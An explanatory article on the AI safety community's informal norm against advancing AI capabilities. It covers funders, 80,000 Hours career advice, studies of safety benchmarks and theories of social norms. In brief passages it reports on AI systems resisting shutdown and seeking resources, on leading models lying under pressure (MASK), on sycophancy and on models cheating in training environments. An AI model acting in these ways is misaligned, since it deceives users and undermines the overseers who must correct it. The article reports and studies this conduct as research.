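# The norm against advancing AI capabilities in the AI safety community, and how it is enforced

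## The community, the companies and how they came to overlap

Many people who fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe believe that one should not help make AI more powerful. No organisation issued this informal rule, and people disagree about what it forbids. They press it on one another in forum arguments, career advice and decisions about money. The rule is awkward for this group because many of its members work at the companies that build the most powerful AI, and some of them founded those companies.

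### Rationalists, effective altruists and their institutions

The fear developed largely in two small movements that shared many members. The rationalists grew up around LessWrong, a website that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009 for people who wanted to reason better. The dangers of AI were an early and constant subject there. Effective altruists try to use evidence and argument to work out how a given amount of money or effort can do the most good. They focused at first mostly on charities for the world's poor, and later took up the welfare of farmed animals and risks that could kill a large share of humanity, including AI. The AI safety community is a loose network of these two movements and other researchers who worry about catastrophic risk from AI. It has no formal membership, and many people who do safety research would not call themselves rationalists or effective altruists.

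Much of the community's debate takes place on three forums. LessWrong is the general one. The Alignment Forum carries more technical research and restricts who may post. Its posts also appear on LessWrong. The Effective Altruism Forum, or EA Forum, serves the effective altruism movement. Lightcone Infrastructure, a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, has some influence over both what people in the community read and where they meet. It runs LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, wrote much of the software behind the EA Forum, and operates Lighthaven, a campus where the community holds conferences and houses visiting researchers.

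Another non-profit, 80,000 Hours, advises people on how to do good with their careers. Its job board has listed jobs at AI companies alongside those at charities and research institutes.

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which looks for highly effective charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Moskovitz made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped the couple give more than $4 billion across all causes and had supported AI safety since 2015. It argued that philanthropists should pay for AI safety work because the rewards for advancing AI come quickly and go to the leading companies, while the risks are uncertain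 and distant and fall on other people.

The same funder has helped keep the forums running. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* recommended $2.96 million over two years, with $2.59 million for LessWrong and exploratory projects and $370,000 as an "exit grant" for the rest of Lightcone's work. By 2025 Lightcone relied mainly on donations from individuals.

### Capabilities, alignment and the fear of catastrophe

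People in this community distinguish progress in AI capabilities from progress in alignment. A system's capabilities are what it can do, such as write software or plan an experiment. Alignment is how well what a system pursues matches what people want from it, and the word also refers to research that tries to achieve that match. A system can be highly capable and badly aligned. Capabilities work is work whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful or to bring more powerful ones sooner. Safety work is research, engineering, security or policy work aimed at reducing the risk of catastrophe. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable models.

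The fear rests on a short argument. Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its aims line by line, so it can end up with aims they did not intend. Almost any aim would be easier to achieve if the system avoided shutdown and gained money, computing power or influence. If the system were also more capable than its overseers, they might discover the mismatch too late to correct it. This could happen quickly, because a system that can do AI research can help to build its own successor. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) calls this runaway self-improvement the "nightmare scenario", but it also lists the fear that people will use AI to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure.

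Warnings about AI predate the companies building it. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a related warning less than a decade later, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Such systems now exist in some form, and many of their builders say the problem of controlling them is unsolved. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI, wrote in September 2026 that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

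Nobody knows how likely the catastrophe is. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10 per cent when asked specifically about humans losing control of advanced systems. These are guesses about an event without precedent, but even 5 per cent is far more risk than people would accept when boarding an aircraft. Someone who takes such odds seriously and thinks that alignment research lags behind capabilities will want more time for alignment research, and capabilities work shortens the time available.

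### The 2017 grant and the founding of Anthropic

Several people with these beliefs helped start the companies. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written a doctoral thesis on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and warned early on about its dangers. Another co-founder, Demis Hassabis, has suggested that it might be best to pause as superintelligence gets close, so that the world's best minds can study the systems in detail. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with Elon Musk and Sam Altman among its founders, and its launch statement emphasized the damage that human-level AI could do if people built or used it badly.

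In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) published its reasons for recommending a $30 million grant to OpenAI, paid at $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other board member, oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money, since OpenAI had other large sources of income.

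Open Philanthropy knew that OpenAI spent most of its effort on advancing the state of the art in AI, and this was part of OpenAI's appeal. Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to organisations in industry that were trying to build transformative AI (roughly, AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did), pushing research forward and employing the best researchers. Only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly met all three criteria. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that worked on risk alone. It had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, but by 2017 it no longer saw any clear disagreement between them.

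If the people building AI are the ones with influence over it, a funder who wants influence for the sake of safety will end up supporting capabilities work. But before any renewal of its support, Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether OpenAI appeared to be a significant positive force for reducing risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's own involvement was helping to make it one.

It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

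Four years later both Amodeis were among the founders of Anthropic. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, writes that the founders quit OpenAI to form the company in 2021 and that it has since pitched itself as the more responsible and safety-minded of the leading AI companies. But several of the founders had already done a great deal to advance capabilities by working on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that made OpenAI well known.

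Much of Anthropic's early money also came from inside the community. Its investors included Moskovitz; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds safety research; and Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur and effective altruist whom a jury later convicted of fraud. By 2023 Moskovitz's fortune had helped fund both OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as the forum where people debated whether either company should exist.

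Safety research moved into the companies along with the people. By 2022, DeepMind and OpenAI had two of the largest AI safety teams. Anthropic has its own, including the Alignment Science team under Evan Hubinger. Companies can offer safety researchers good salaries, a great deal of computing power and access to unreleased models. Young researchers who wanted to reduce the risk from AI and asked where the best-equipped teams were would often hear of a company whose work was adding to that risk.

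### The "fossil fuel community"

In August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read among rationalists, compared this arrangement to a single "fossil fuel community" of oil companies and environmental activists. In his analogy, Exxon and Shell would work on fossil fuel capabilities, and Greenpeace and the Sierra Club would work on fossil fuel safety. They would all go to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get tired of protesting and go into coal.

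The comparison stuck because it described the community's social ties fairly well. Many people in AI safety believed that unaligned AI could end the world, that nobody yet knew how to align it, and that the best hope was to delay superintelligence until somebody did. Yet they were friends with people who worked on making AI more powerful, and congratulated them on their new projects. Environmentalists do not treat oil executives this way. Alexander reported that the most common question from readers of his posts on AI safety was why the movement was not more hostile to the companies.

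He argued that hostility would sacrifice too much. The companies paid for safety teams that did good work and gave them access to the latest models, and they were at least listening to proposals for a common policy on publishing dangerous results. The movement also needed recruits from among AI researchers, who mostly like AI research and might come to see the movement the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. A shaming campaign would also do the most harm to the companies most responsive to shame.

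The comparison with oil companies and environmentalists is inexact in places, and the differences help to explain how the overlap arose. Concern about AI was among the stated motives for founding OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas nobody founded Shell out of concern for the climate. Greenpeace can measure pollution from outside a refinery, but some alignment research requires the most advanced models, which the companies own. People inside the companies may also regard building AI and aligning it as a single job, much as an aircraft maker both builds aeroplanes and stops them crashing. Alexander allowed that this view sounds plausible on the surface, but it is less reassuring to someone who thinks the first serious AI failure would kill everybody.

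### The position in late 2026

As of December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead the field, and talk of human extinction has moved from the forums into public statements by company leaders and staff. In January Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023, and blamed shifting political fashion for the neglect of the risks. In September he and Altman, who runs OpenAI, both called for slower development, though Altman added that this did not mean stopping. Compton and Lachter (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*, reported that they also urged world leaders to work together on governing AI. That month, after a colleague resigned in protest, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per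 cent and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He was referring to future systems and considered the risk from current models low, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Christiano, the former housemate and adviser, joined OpenAI's board in the same week. Critics call such warnings hype that helps to raise the companies' valuations, yet Anthropic has also included the danger in a legal document. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, found "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" among the warnings to investors in its October filing to sell shares. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and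 played the danger down. Development has continued alongside the warnings, and OpenAI says that on 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

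## What counts as contributing to capabilities

An AI company needs many people besides those who design its models. Security engineers guard the models' files, safety researchers test the models for deception, and other staff raise money, sell the models or build the website where customers use them. People who tell others not to contribute to capabilities disagree about which of these jobs count, partly because they use the phrase for three different rules.

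### Three rules under one name

The narrowest rule forbids capabilities work wherever someone does it, so a university researcher who finds a cheaper way to train large models breaks it. A wider rule forbids working at a frontier AI company in any role, on the grounds that all employees, including the safety team, help the company succeed. Other people object mainly to publishing ideas that would help someone else build more powerful AI. Their rule would bar even a researcher at a charity from publishing a way to make a model learn faster that they noticed while studying how it works inside.

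The strictest views on publishing come from *Anonymous advice*, a collection of answers from 11 unnamed experts published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Expert 5, who thought nobody had a plan to stop AI from destroying the world, condemned publishing advances, releasing models or code, and showing off results that might draw more people into the field. Expert 5 thought readers could still work for an AI company that kept its research closed and did not push the frontier, because "Closed is cooperating. Open is defecting." Expert 3 advised people not to advance capabilities and, if they had to, to do it in private, but warned that teams promising to go private when it matters tend to publish their insights until it is too late.

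The rules can conflict. Someone who is mainly worried about publication might prefer a secretive company to a university group that publishes everything, while someone who objects to the companies themselves would choose the university.

### The 80,000 Hours rule of thumb

In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), 80,000 Hours endorses a rule of thumb against work "where a primary effect is to accelerate progress to transformative AI". It considers the rule "pretty reasonable" while nobody knows how to build such AI safely, but does not think it settles every case. Because the rule covers only work where acceleration is a primary effect, it can allow alignment research that happens to speed up AI a little. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk on balance even when it also accelerates the field.

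The review then sorts jobs at the companies. It favours these:

- alignment research and related technical work, such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and threat modelling;
- some research and advocacy on how to govern AI;
- writing and running the company's policies for releasing models safely;
- information security, especially protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from theft.

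Unless the applicant has great trust in the company's leadership and structure, 80,000 Hours recommends avoiding research and engineering jobs that make models more powerful, along with jobs in business, product, marketing, design, communications, fundraising, sales, personnel and operations. It makes an exception for some supporting roles, such as an operations job that helps a safety team work with the rest of the company.

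This broad idea of acceleration includes recruiting and fundraising, because a company with more staff and money can build its next model sooner. 80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful systems is beneficial regardless of how responsible the company is, but that the benefit of working in its communications department depends on how responsible it is.

According to the EA Forum version of *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, 80,000 Hours decided in May 2024 to revise the review because the previous year's events had made it more concerned about working for these companies. The resulting August 2024 text was still the latest substantial update in September 2026.

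### Expert 6's questions

Expert 6 thought the simple view that capabilities work is bad because it brings artificial general intelligence (AGI) closer was right on average but too crude to be much use. AGI is, roughly, AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. Expert 6 suggested asking about each of a project's effects separately instead of labeling it "capabilities".

- **Does it remove a bottleneck to AGI?** The main example is anything that makes it more efficient to train large models that understand the world, such as a better architecture, a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model during training) or better hardware. The effect is smaller if other people are doing nearly the same work, or if the result depends on quirks of today's models.
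- **Does it draw in investment?** An impressive result may encourage others to work on those bottlenecks or to spend more on training.
- **Does it change the speed of later progress?** Higher spending now could leave less room for a sudden jump in spending near AGI, which would give people longer to study almost-general systems. The extra spending would probably pay for some bottleneck work too.
- **Does it change the risk of misalignment?** Some work makes a model more useful without giving it a deeper understanding of the world, which many people regard as a main source of the danger.
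- **Does it enable alignment research?** Some methods of supervising AI use other AI systems to help with the evaluation, and these need capable models.
- **How will people use and disclose it?** Secrecy can remove much of the harm, but it can fail, and it also keeps useful results from other alignment researchers.

Expert 6 concluded that publishing work on capabilities bottlenecks was probably harmful on balance, though not obviously so. Expert 6 thought people should avoid such work, even if it would help their careers, unless it clearly benefited alignment or came with careful precautions. People whose alignment projects also involved a bottleneck were advised to talk to others first, but Expert 6 expected most of them to go ahead, because one project that isn't aimed at improving capabilities adds little to the many that are. In Expert 6's view, students could mostly stop worrying, because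 very few student projects have much effect either way.

These questions are better than a label, but hard to answer. Nobody can observe how much investment a paper caused, and Expert 6 admitted that the conclusion depended on difficult judgement calls, such as how much experiments on real models are worth compared with theory.

### Seven disputed kinds of work

Expert 6 did not discuss particular jobs, but applying the questions to seven jobs gives rough answers. Disclosure depends more on the employer than on the kind of work.

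| Work | Removes a bottleneck to AGI? | Draws in money or users? | Reduces risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Probably not | Yes, a great deal | Yes, at least in current models |
| Interpretability | Only if the findings improve training | Some, by reassuring customers | Yes, if the methods work |
| Capability benchmarks | Indirectly, as targets for developers | Yes, when scores rise | Yes, as a warning |
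| Training environments | Often | Yes | Only if they teach or test safe behaviour |
| Information security | No | A little, through customers' trust | Yes, by preventing theft |
| A model's character | Probably not | Some | Yes, if good behaviour lasts under pressure |
| Front-end engineering | No | Yes | Rarely |

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example. People compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. 80,000 Hours notes that RLHF has helped people control models and has arguably also sped up the whole field. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) is more critical, pointing out that users prefer smarter models, so training on their preferences about summaries, answers and code can amount to making the model more intelligent. Expert 6 replied in effect that an aligned model is more useful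 but understands the world no better. Both descriptions can be true. RLHF does well on the question about bottlenecks but badly on the one about investment, because a chatbot that does what people ask is much easier to sell.

A capability benchmark is a standard test of what models can do. It gives developers a target to compete over, but it also shows everyone else how capable models have become, which can guide policy. Which effect is stronger depends partly on who sees the results. A public leaderboard mostly encourages competition, while a private test for dangerous skills whose results go to a government mostly provides warning.

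Building training environments has become harder to defend since 80,000 Hours last rewrote its review, in August 2024. Companies such as Mechanize build these environments, in which a model practises simulated tasks, such as repairing faulty software, and is scored automatically. 80,000 Hours wrote then that people generally saw work after a model's initial training as less likely to speed up transformative AI, because scale, data and algorithms would contribute more to the next generation of models. The following month OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its skill at mathematics and programming from reinforcement learning of this kind. An environment that teaches general skill at programming or research now looks close to what Expert 6 meant by bottleneck work. An environment that catches models cheating has a quite different purpose, though it may need almost the same engineering.

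Information security is the easiest of the seven to defend. But Expert 8 warned that even a pure gain in safety can be dangerous if it encourages a company to deploy a model it would otherwise have considered too risky, and that concern applies to information security too.

Shaping a model's character means deciding what values and manner it should have and training it to have them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith went to Anthropic to do this work. Hendrycks and Mazeika distinguish intellectual virtues from moral ones. An agent can be knowledgeable and quick-witted without being honest or kind, so training a model to be honest need not make it cleverer. The main effect of training it to be charming may be to attract subscribers.

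80,000 Hours sorts front-end engineers, who build the part of a product that users see, with the roles that contribute to capabilities because their work helps the company make money, although it removes no technical obstacle. The team can matter more than the job title. According to Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024), 80,000 Hours took down an advertisement for a full-stack engineer, who builds both the visible part of a product and the systems behind it. The job was on a "human data" team, and 80,000 Hours thought it looked more focused on capabilities than the original posting had.

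### Attempts to measure the overlap

Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted researchers to measure the overlap between safety and capabilities instead of arguing about it. They used the term "capabilities externalities" for gains in general capability that are a side effect of pursuing a safety goal. If a method raises a model's score on a safety test but also makes the model more capable in general, it hasn't clearly improved safety, because greater capability can reduce some risks and increase others. They recommended that researchers test every new method on both its safety goal and a measure of general capability, such as accuracy at recognising images. The most cautious researchers would look for methods with almost no effect on the capability measure.

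Some people objected that certain safety problems can't be studied without more capable models. Hendrycks and Mazeika answered that there were already plenty of neglected problems to work on, and that safety researchers could leave advancing capabilities to the rest of the field.

Two years later Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined the safety benchmarks themselves. "Safetywashing" means presenting improvements in capability as improvements in safety. The team, which included Hendrycks and Mazeika, put the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks into a matrix *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1. They then found the first principal component, *PC₁*, the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most. The capability score of model *i* was

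(*B* · *PC₁*)ᵢ

This single number accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the chat models' results. The team then calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on each safety benchmark, with every benchmark arranged so that a higher score meant safer. A Spearman correlation of 1 means that the models rank in the same order on capability and safety, and −1 means that the order is reversed.

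| Benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages; used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| TAP | Resisting automated attempts to get round safeguards | −0.43 |
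| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. More capable models knew more about what is ethical, but they did not behave better in the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, and they flattered users more.

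Whether work on calibration counts as contributing to capabilities could depend on the metric. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are correct. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the sum of calibration error and a "refinement" term, which is small when a model gets nearly everything right. Among language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for calibration error alone.

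These figures show whether a benchmark distinguishes safer models from more capable ones, but not what a particular researcher's work does. Larger models do better on TruthfulQA, but someone who makes an existing model more truthful may not have made it more capable. Ren and colleagues considered holding the model constant in such comparisons, but answered that researchers tend to abandon such practices once a benchmark becomes popular. They also argued, less convincingly, that many methods for supervising very capable AI were repackaged capabilities work, because scores on the datasets used to develop them, QuALITY and the science test GPQA, tracked capability so closely. GPQA's creators offered it for experiments in which people try to get reliable answers from a system that knows more than they do, and a dataset of hard questions can serve that purpose even if more capable models answer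 more of them correctly. The study also left out interpretability, one of the most disputed cases, because it had no well-established benchmarks.

Several members of the same team later helped produce *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which refined the result with a test designed to separate honesty from accuracy. The paper found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and that many leading models would lie under pressure.

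In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of them. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative, so more capable models tended to do worse. BBQ-accuracy, often the only bias measure that companies report for a new model, behaved more like a test of reasoning than of bias. Two benchmarks were more likely to rank models similarly if both used an AI judge to mark answers than if both covered the same subject.

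Small samples can also mislead. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied tests for AI agents, which take actions as well as answering questions. In one test, R-Judge, a model has to spot unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did. Models with more general knowledge were better at judging the records overall (a correlation of 0.71), but hardly better at recognising the harmless ones (0.16). The second correlation was 0.85 when the team had tested only nine models. Ren, Basart and colleagues used 26 chat models, so their exact numbers are somewhat uncertain, although the most extreme ones are unlikely to be due to chance.

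A good safety score may also have little to do with real danger. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 per cent relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, which ignore how serious each failure would be. The paper notes that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm it does. A researcher could therefore pass Hendrycks and Mazeika's test, by improving a safety score without raising capabilities, and still not make a catastrophe any less likely.

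### Whether the line is too blurred to use

Expert 8 thought that the distinction between safety and capabilities made sense in the abstract but often should not guide what people do. Interpretability, robustness and the alignment of current models can all plausibly advance both. The boundary has also moved. Expert 8 wrote that safety researchers had treated interpretability and work on existing models as marginal several years earlier, and that many now saw them as valuable. Expert 8 expected the same to happen to other subjects that look like capabilities research, such as continual learning, and wanted people worried about AI to spread out across the field.

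Expert 8 also argued that one more person would hardly matter, because they would join about 6,000 authors who had attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021. But this assumes that all researchers contribute equally. Expert 9 thought that AI talent was so concentrated that the best researchers and engineers each made a large difference, and a community that recruits mathematically gifted people should probably expect to produce a few of them. Expert 8 did not extend the argument to large companies or funders, who in this view should still consider whether they are supporting safety or capabilities work.

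People still find the line hard to draw. In January 2026 the show notes for The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview with Ryan Kidd of the MATS research training programme, mentioned the "blurred line between safety and capabilities work". Some cases are clear, though. Designing a more efficient way to train the next frontier model is capabilities work, and guarding its weights is not. Expert 9 thought that much of the most promising alignment work has implications for capabilities, while capabilities work helps alignment only rarely and by accident. If so, alignment researchers have more reason than others to cite the overlap in defence of their work.

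### Whether safety research at the companies does harm

Ellen attacked the line from the other direction. On this view even technical safety research does harm on balance when someone does it at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so sorting jobs within the companies misses the point. Ellen gave four reasons:

- Safety researchers cannot catch up, because other engineers keep making the models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world.
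- Safety work feeds capabilities. Tools for inspecting and aligning models help turn them into products, and research into dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. Such findings are infohazards, meaning true information whose spread could cause harm.
- Companies under competitive pressure can move safety researchers onto other work, and long hours among well-paid colleagues can distort their judgement.
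- A visible safety team helps a company recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and reassure customers.

The second reason has the most support from the history of RLHF, and the third has less evidence. Ellen had heard indirectly that Google managers were making safety researchers spend some of their hours on the company's Gemini models, but said this was unconfirmed. Much of the argument depends on the first reason, because if safety research cannot succeed, nothing offsets its downsides. Ellen's post asserted that safety research cannot succeed but did not demonstrate it.

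Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the original 80,000 Hours review, replied that 80,000 Hours disagreed and thought even some non-safety roles at the companies could be the best step for certain readers. Another commenter argued that if someone refused a safety job, it would just go to a person less skilled and less concerned about the danger, and the company would still advertise its safety team. Ellen thought the commenter was considering each person's choice in isolation. She said that if organisations such as 80,000 Hours stopped recommending the companies, a whole community might see that it needed to restrict the companies' work.

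In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd agreed with critics that technical safety research sometimes improves capabilities and so accelerates AI. But Todd argued that AI would still be advancing very fast without this research, and preferred a world with many researchers tracking the largest risks, even if that made AI advance somewhat faster. Todd granted that this reasoning fails for anyone who thinks aligning or controlling advanced AI is impossible.

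## Is it a social norm, and who holds it?

Whether a group has a social norm against something depends both on whether its members disapprove of it and on whether they believe the others avoid it and would object to someone who did it. People in the AI safety community often talk as though they had a norm against capabilities work, but they have written far more about what they think is right than about what they expect of each other.

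### Bicchieri's definition

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, defines a social norm by what people know, prefer and expect. Suppose that a rule *R* applies to situations of type *S* in a population *P*. *R* is a social norm in *P* if enough members of *P* satisfy two conditions:

- **Contingency.** The person knows that *R* exists and that it applies to *S*.
- **Conditional preference.** The person prefers to follow *R* in *S*, provided they believe that enough members of *P* follow it and that enough members of *P* expect them to follow it too.

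Bicchieri distinguishes empirical expectations, which are beliefs about what others do, from normative expectations, which are beliefs about what others expect of you. Some people conform because they accept that others are entitled to expect it of them. Other people conform only if they also think somebody may punish or reward them.

Anyone who satisfies both conditions is a conditional follower of the norm, but they become an actual follower only once they hold both expectations. A norm can therefore exist while few people follow it. People can also evade a norm without breaking it. Bicchieri's example is the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help they would have to repay.

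The definition is meant for situations where people's interests conflict but all could gain by cooperating. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A narrowly selfish player would most like to defect while the other cooperates. Someone who follows a norm of cooperation would most like both players to cooperate, then both to defect, and would least like to cooperate alone. Suppose the players are engineers who fear AI, and cooperating means turning down a well-paid capabilities job. An engineer who follows a norm against such jobs will give up the money if the others do, but doesn't want to be the only one.

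A personal moral rule differs from a social norm because it doesn't depend on other people. Someone who would refuse the job even if all their friends took such jobs has a moral rule. Bicchieri suggests testing for this by asking a person who always tells the truth whether they would still do so in a world of liars. Career advice need not depend on other people either. A reader can follow the 80,000 Hours rule of thumb because the reasons seem good, without caring whether anyone else does. A formal policy is a written rule with official penalties, whereas the penalties for breaking a social norm are informal and range from gossip to ostracism, and some norms have none.

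An engineer who turns down a job at OpenAI could be following a norm, a conviction or a piece of advice, and an observer can't tell which from the decision alone. Distinguishing them requires finding out what people expect.

### The 80,000 Hours survey

For *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce the risk from AI should be open to jobs that also advance capabilities. It chose people it considered well informed and knew to have a range of views. Eleven replied, and it published their answers in full with minor edits. Expert 11 referred to GPT-4 as a future model, so at least that answer predates March 2023.

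| Expert | Default view of such jobs | Main reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permits | Junior staff gain valuable skills; avoid fundraising and publicity |
| 2 | Permits | Some safety research is closely tied to capabilities |
| 3 | Opposes | Exception for private work that alignment research requires |
| 4 | Permits | Keep friends who worry about AI; seek influence only from a very senior job |
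| 5 | Opposes | Exception for closed companies that don't push the frontier |
| 6 | Permits | Avoid work on bottlenecks without a clear benefit to alignment |
| 7 | Opposes | Exception for work with a big payoff of another kind |
| 8 | Favours | People worried about AI should be present throughout the field |
| 9 | Opposes | Talented people should work on alignment whenever possible |
| 10 | Favours | One engineer usually does little harm, and the benefits can outweigh it |
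| 11 | Favours | The person must improve good faith between the leading companies |

Four experts opposed capabilities jobs by default, four permitted them on conditions and three leaned in favour. These categories are rough. Expert 11, for instance, said people should stay out of capabilities research altogether if they couldn't judge their own effect on relations between the companies. None of the eleven proposed a ban without exceptions or approved of every capabilities job.

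One reader of the 80,000 Hours survey wrote on LessWrong that the experts were split between "obviously bad" and "unclear, balance of trade-offs". The reader added that the undecided experts mostly relied on debatable assumptions, such as that one more researcher would hardly speed up capabilities or that a junior employee could influence a large organisation. Experts 8, 10 and 11 do not fit easily into either group, because they thought that such jobs could often do more good than harm.

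The tally shows that well-informed people who took the danger seriously hadn't settled on a rule. It can't show how common each view was, because 80,000 Hours had deliberately sought out people who disagreed and half of them didn't reply.

The survey also asked what a person should do rather than what the experts thought other people did or expected, though a few experts mentioned this anyway. Expert 2 described a "common message" that effective altruists should work only on purer kinds of safety research. Expert 10 thought the effective altruism community worried too much about speeding up capabilities, and Expert 9 referred to organisations that the community often criticised for their capabilities work. These three disagreed about whether the disapproval was justified, but all had noticed it, which is some evidence of a normative expectation.

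Anyone who looked to 80,000 Hours for the community's expectations would have found a more permissive message. The overall recommendation in its career review *Should you work at a leading AI lab*, which drew on this survey and a second one, was "it's complicated". In a later version, 80,000 Hours called working at a frontier AI company "an important option to consider", apart from the roles it advised people to avoid.

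### Do members expect others to abstain?

Some of the people who most wanted a norm complained that they saw no sign of one. In 2022 an effective altruist asked on the EA Forum why they kept meeting capabilities researchers and people who sold AI, when the movement supposedly agreed that this work was terrible. The poster had just asked someone about the ethics of selling AI and got little more than a shrug. They guessed that at least a fifth of the community thought ordinary capabilities work was really terrible. They argued for ostracism, saying that if any legal conduct other than sexual misconduct could get a person excluded from the movement's spaces, it should be this.

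The poster believed that disapproval of capabilities work was widespread, but did not see people abstaining from it or being punished for doing it. They felt that a competing norm of being charitable about other people's motives made it hard even to raise the subject. They also thought social pressure could work. For example, they said their own veganism probably came partly from wanting the approval of people they admired, which is the kind of conditional preference a norm depends on.

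Several commenters opposed ostracism. One said it would be a huge error to shun the people who had set up safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. Another pointed out that the safety community was much smaller than the capabilities field, and that shunning might simply turn capabilities researchers against alignment. The poster then suggested a milder arrangement, in which people who took capabilities jobs would earn the benefit of the doubt by making specific commitments in advance, much as some company founders pledge money to charity. One commenter had defended tolerance, arguing that capabilities jobs were among the best ways to learn useful skills. Asked about it four years later, this commenter said that the poster had been closer to the truth, but that both should have asked whether anyone could draw a clear line between alignment and capabilities research.

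In 2023 Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that Yudkowsky had co-founded, wrote on LessWrong that pushing the frontier of AI capabilities was antisocial. Soares asked everyone doing it on purpose and for its own sake to stop until people understood what they were building. The request exempted alignment researchers whose work sometimes advanced capabilities as a side effect.

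A commenter objected that nobody would recognise themselves in this description, because a researcher can always call the harm a side effect. Another reader, who was looking for a safety job without success, asked whether the request covered front-end work at OpenAI, infrastructure at a company behind the frontier, a hedge fund that invested in AI, or non-AI engineering at Google. One person answered that making products with existing AI was fine, but that front-end or infrastructure work for a company advancing capabilities was not. The reader was keen to comply but did not know where the rule applied, which Bicchieri's contingency condition requires.

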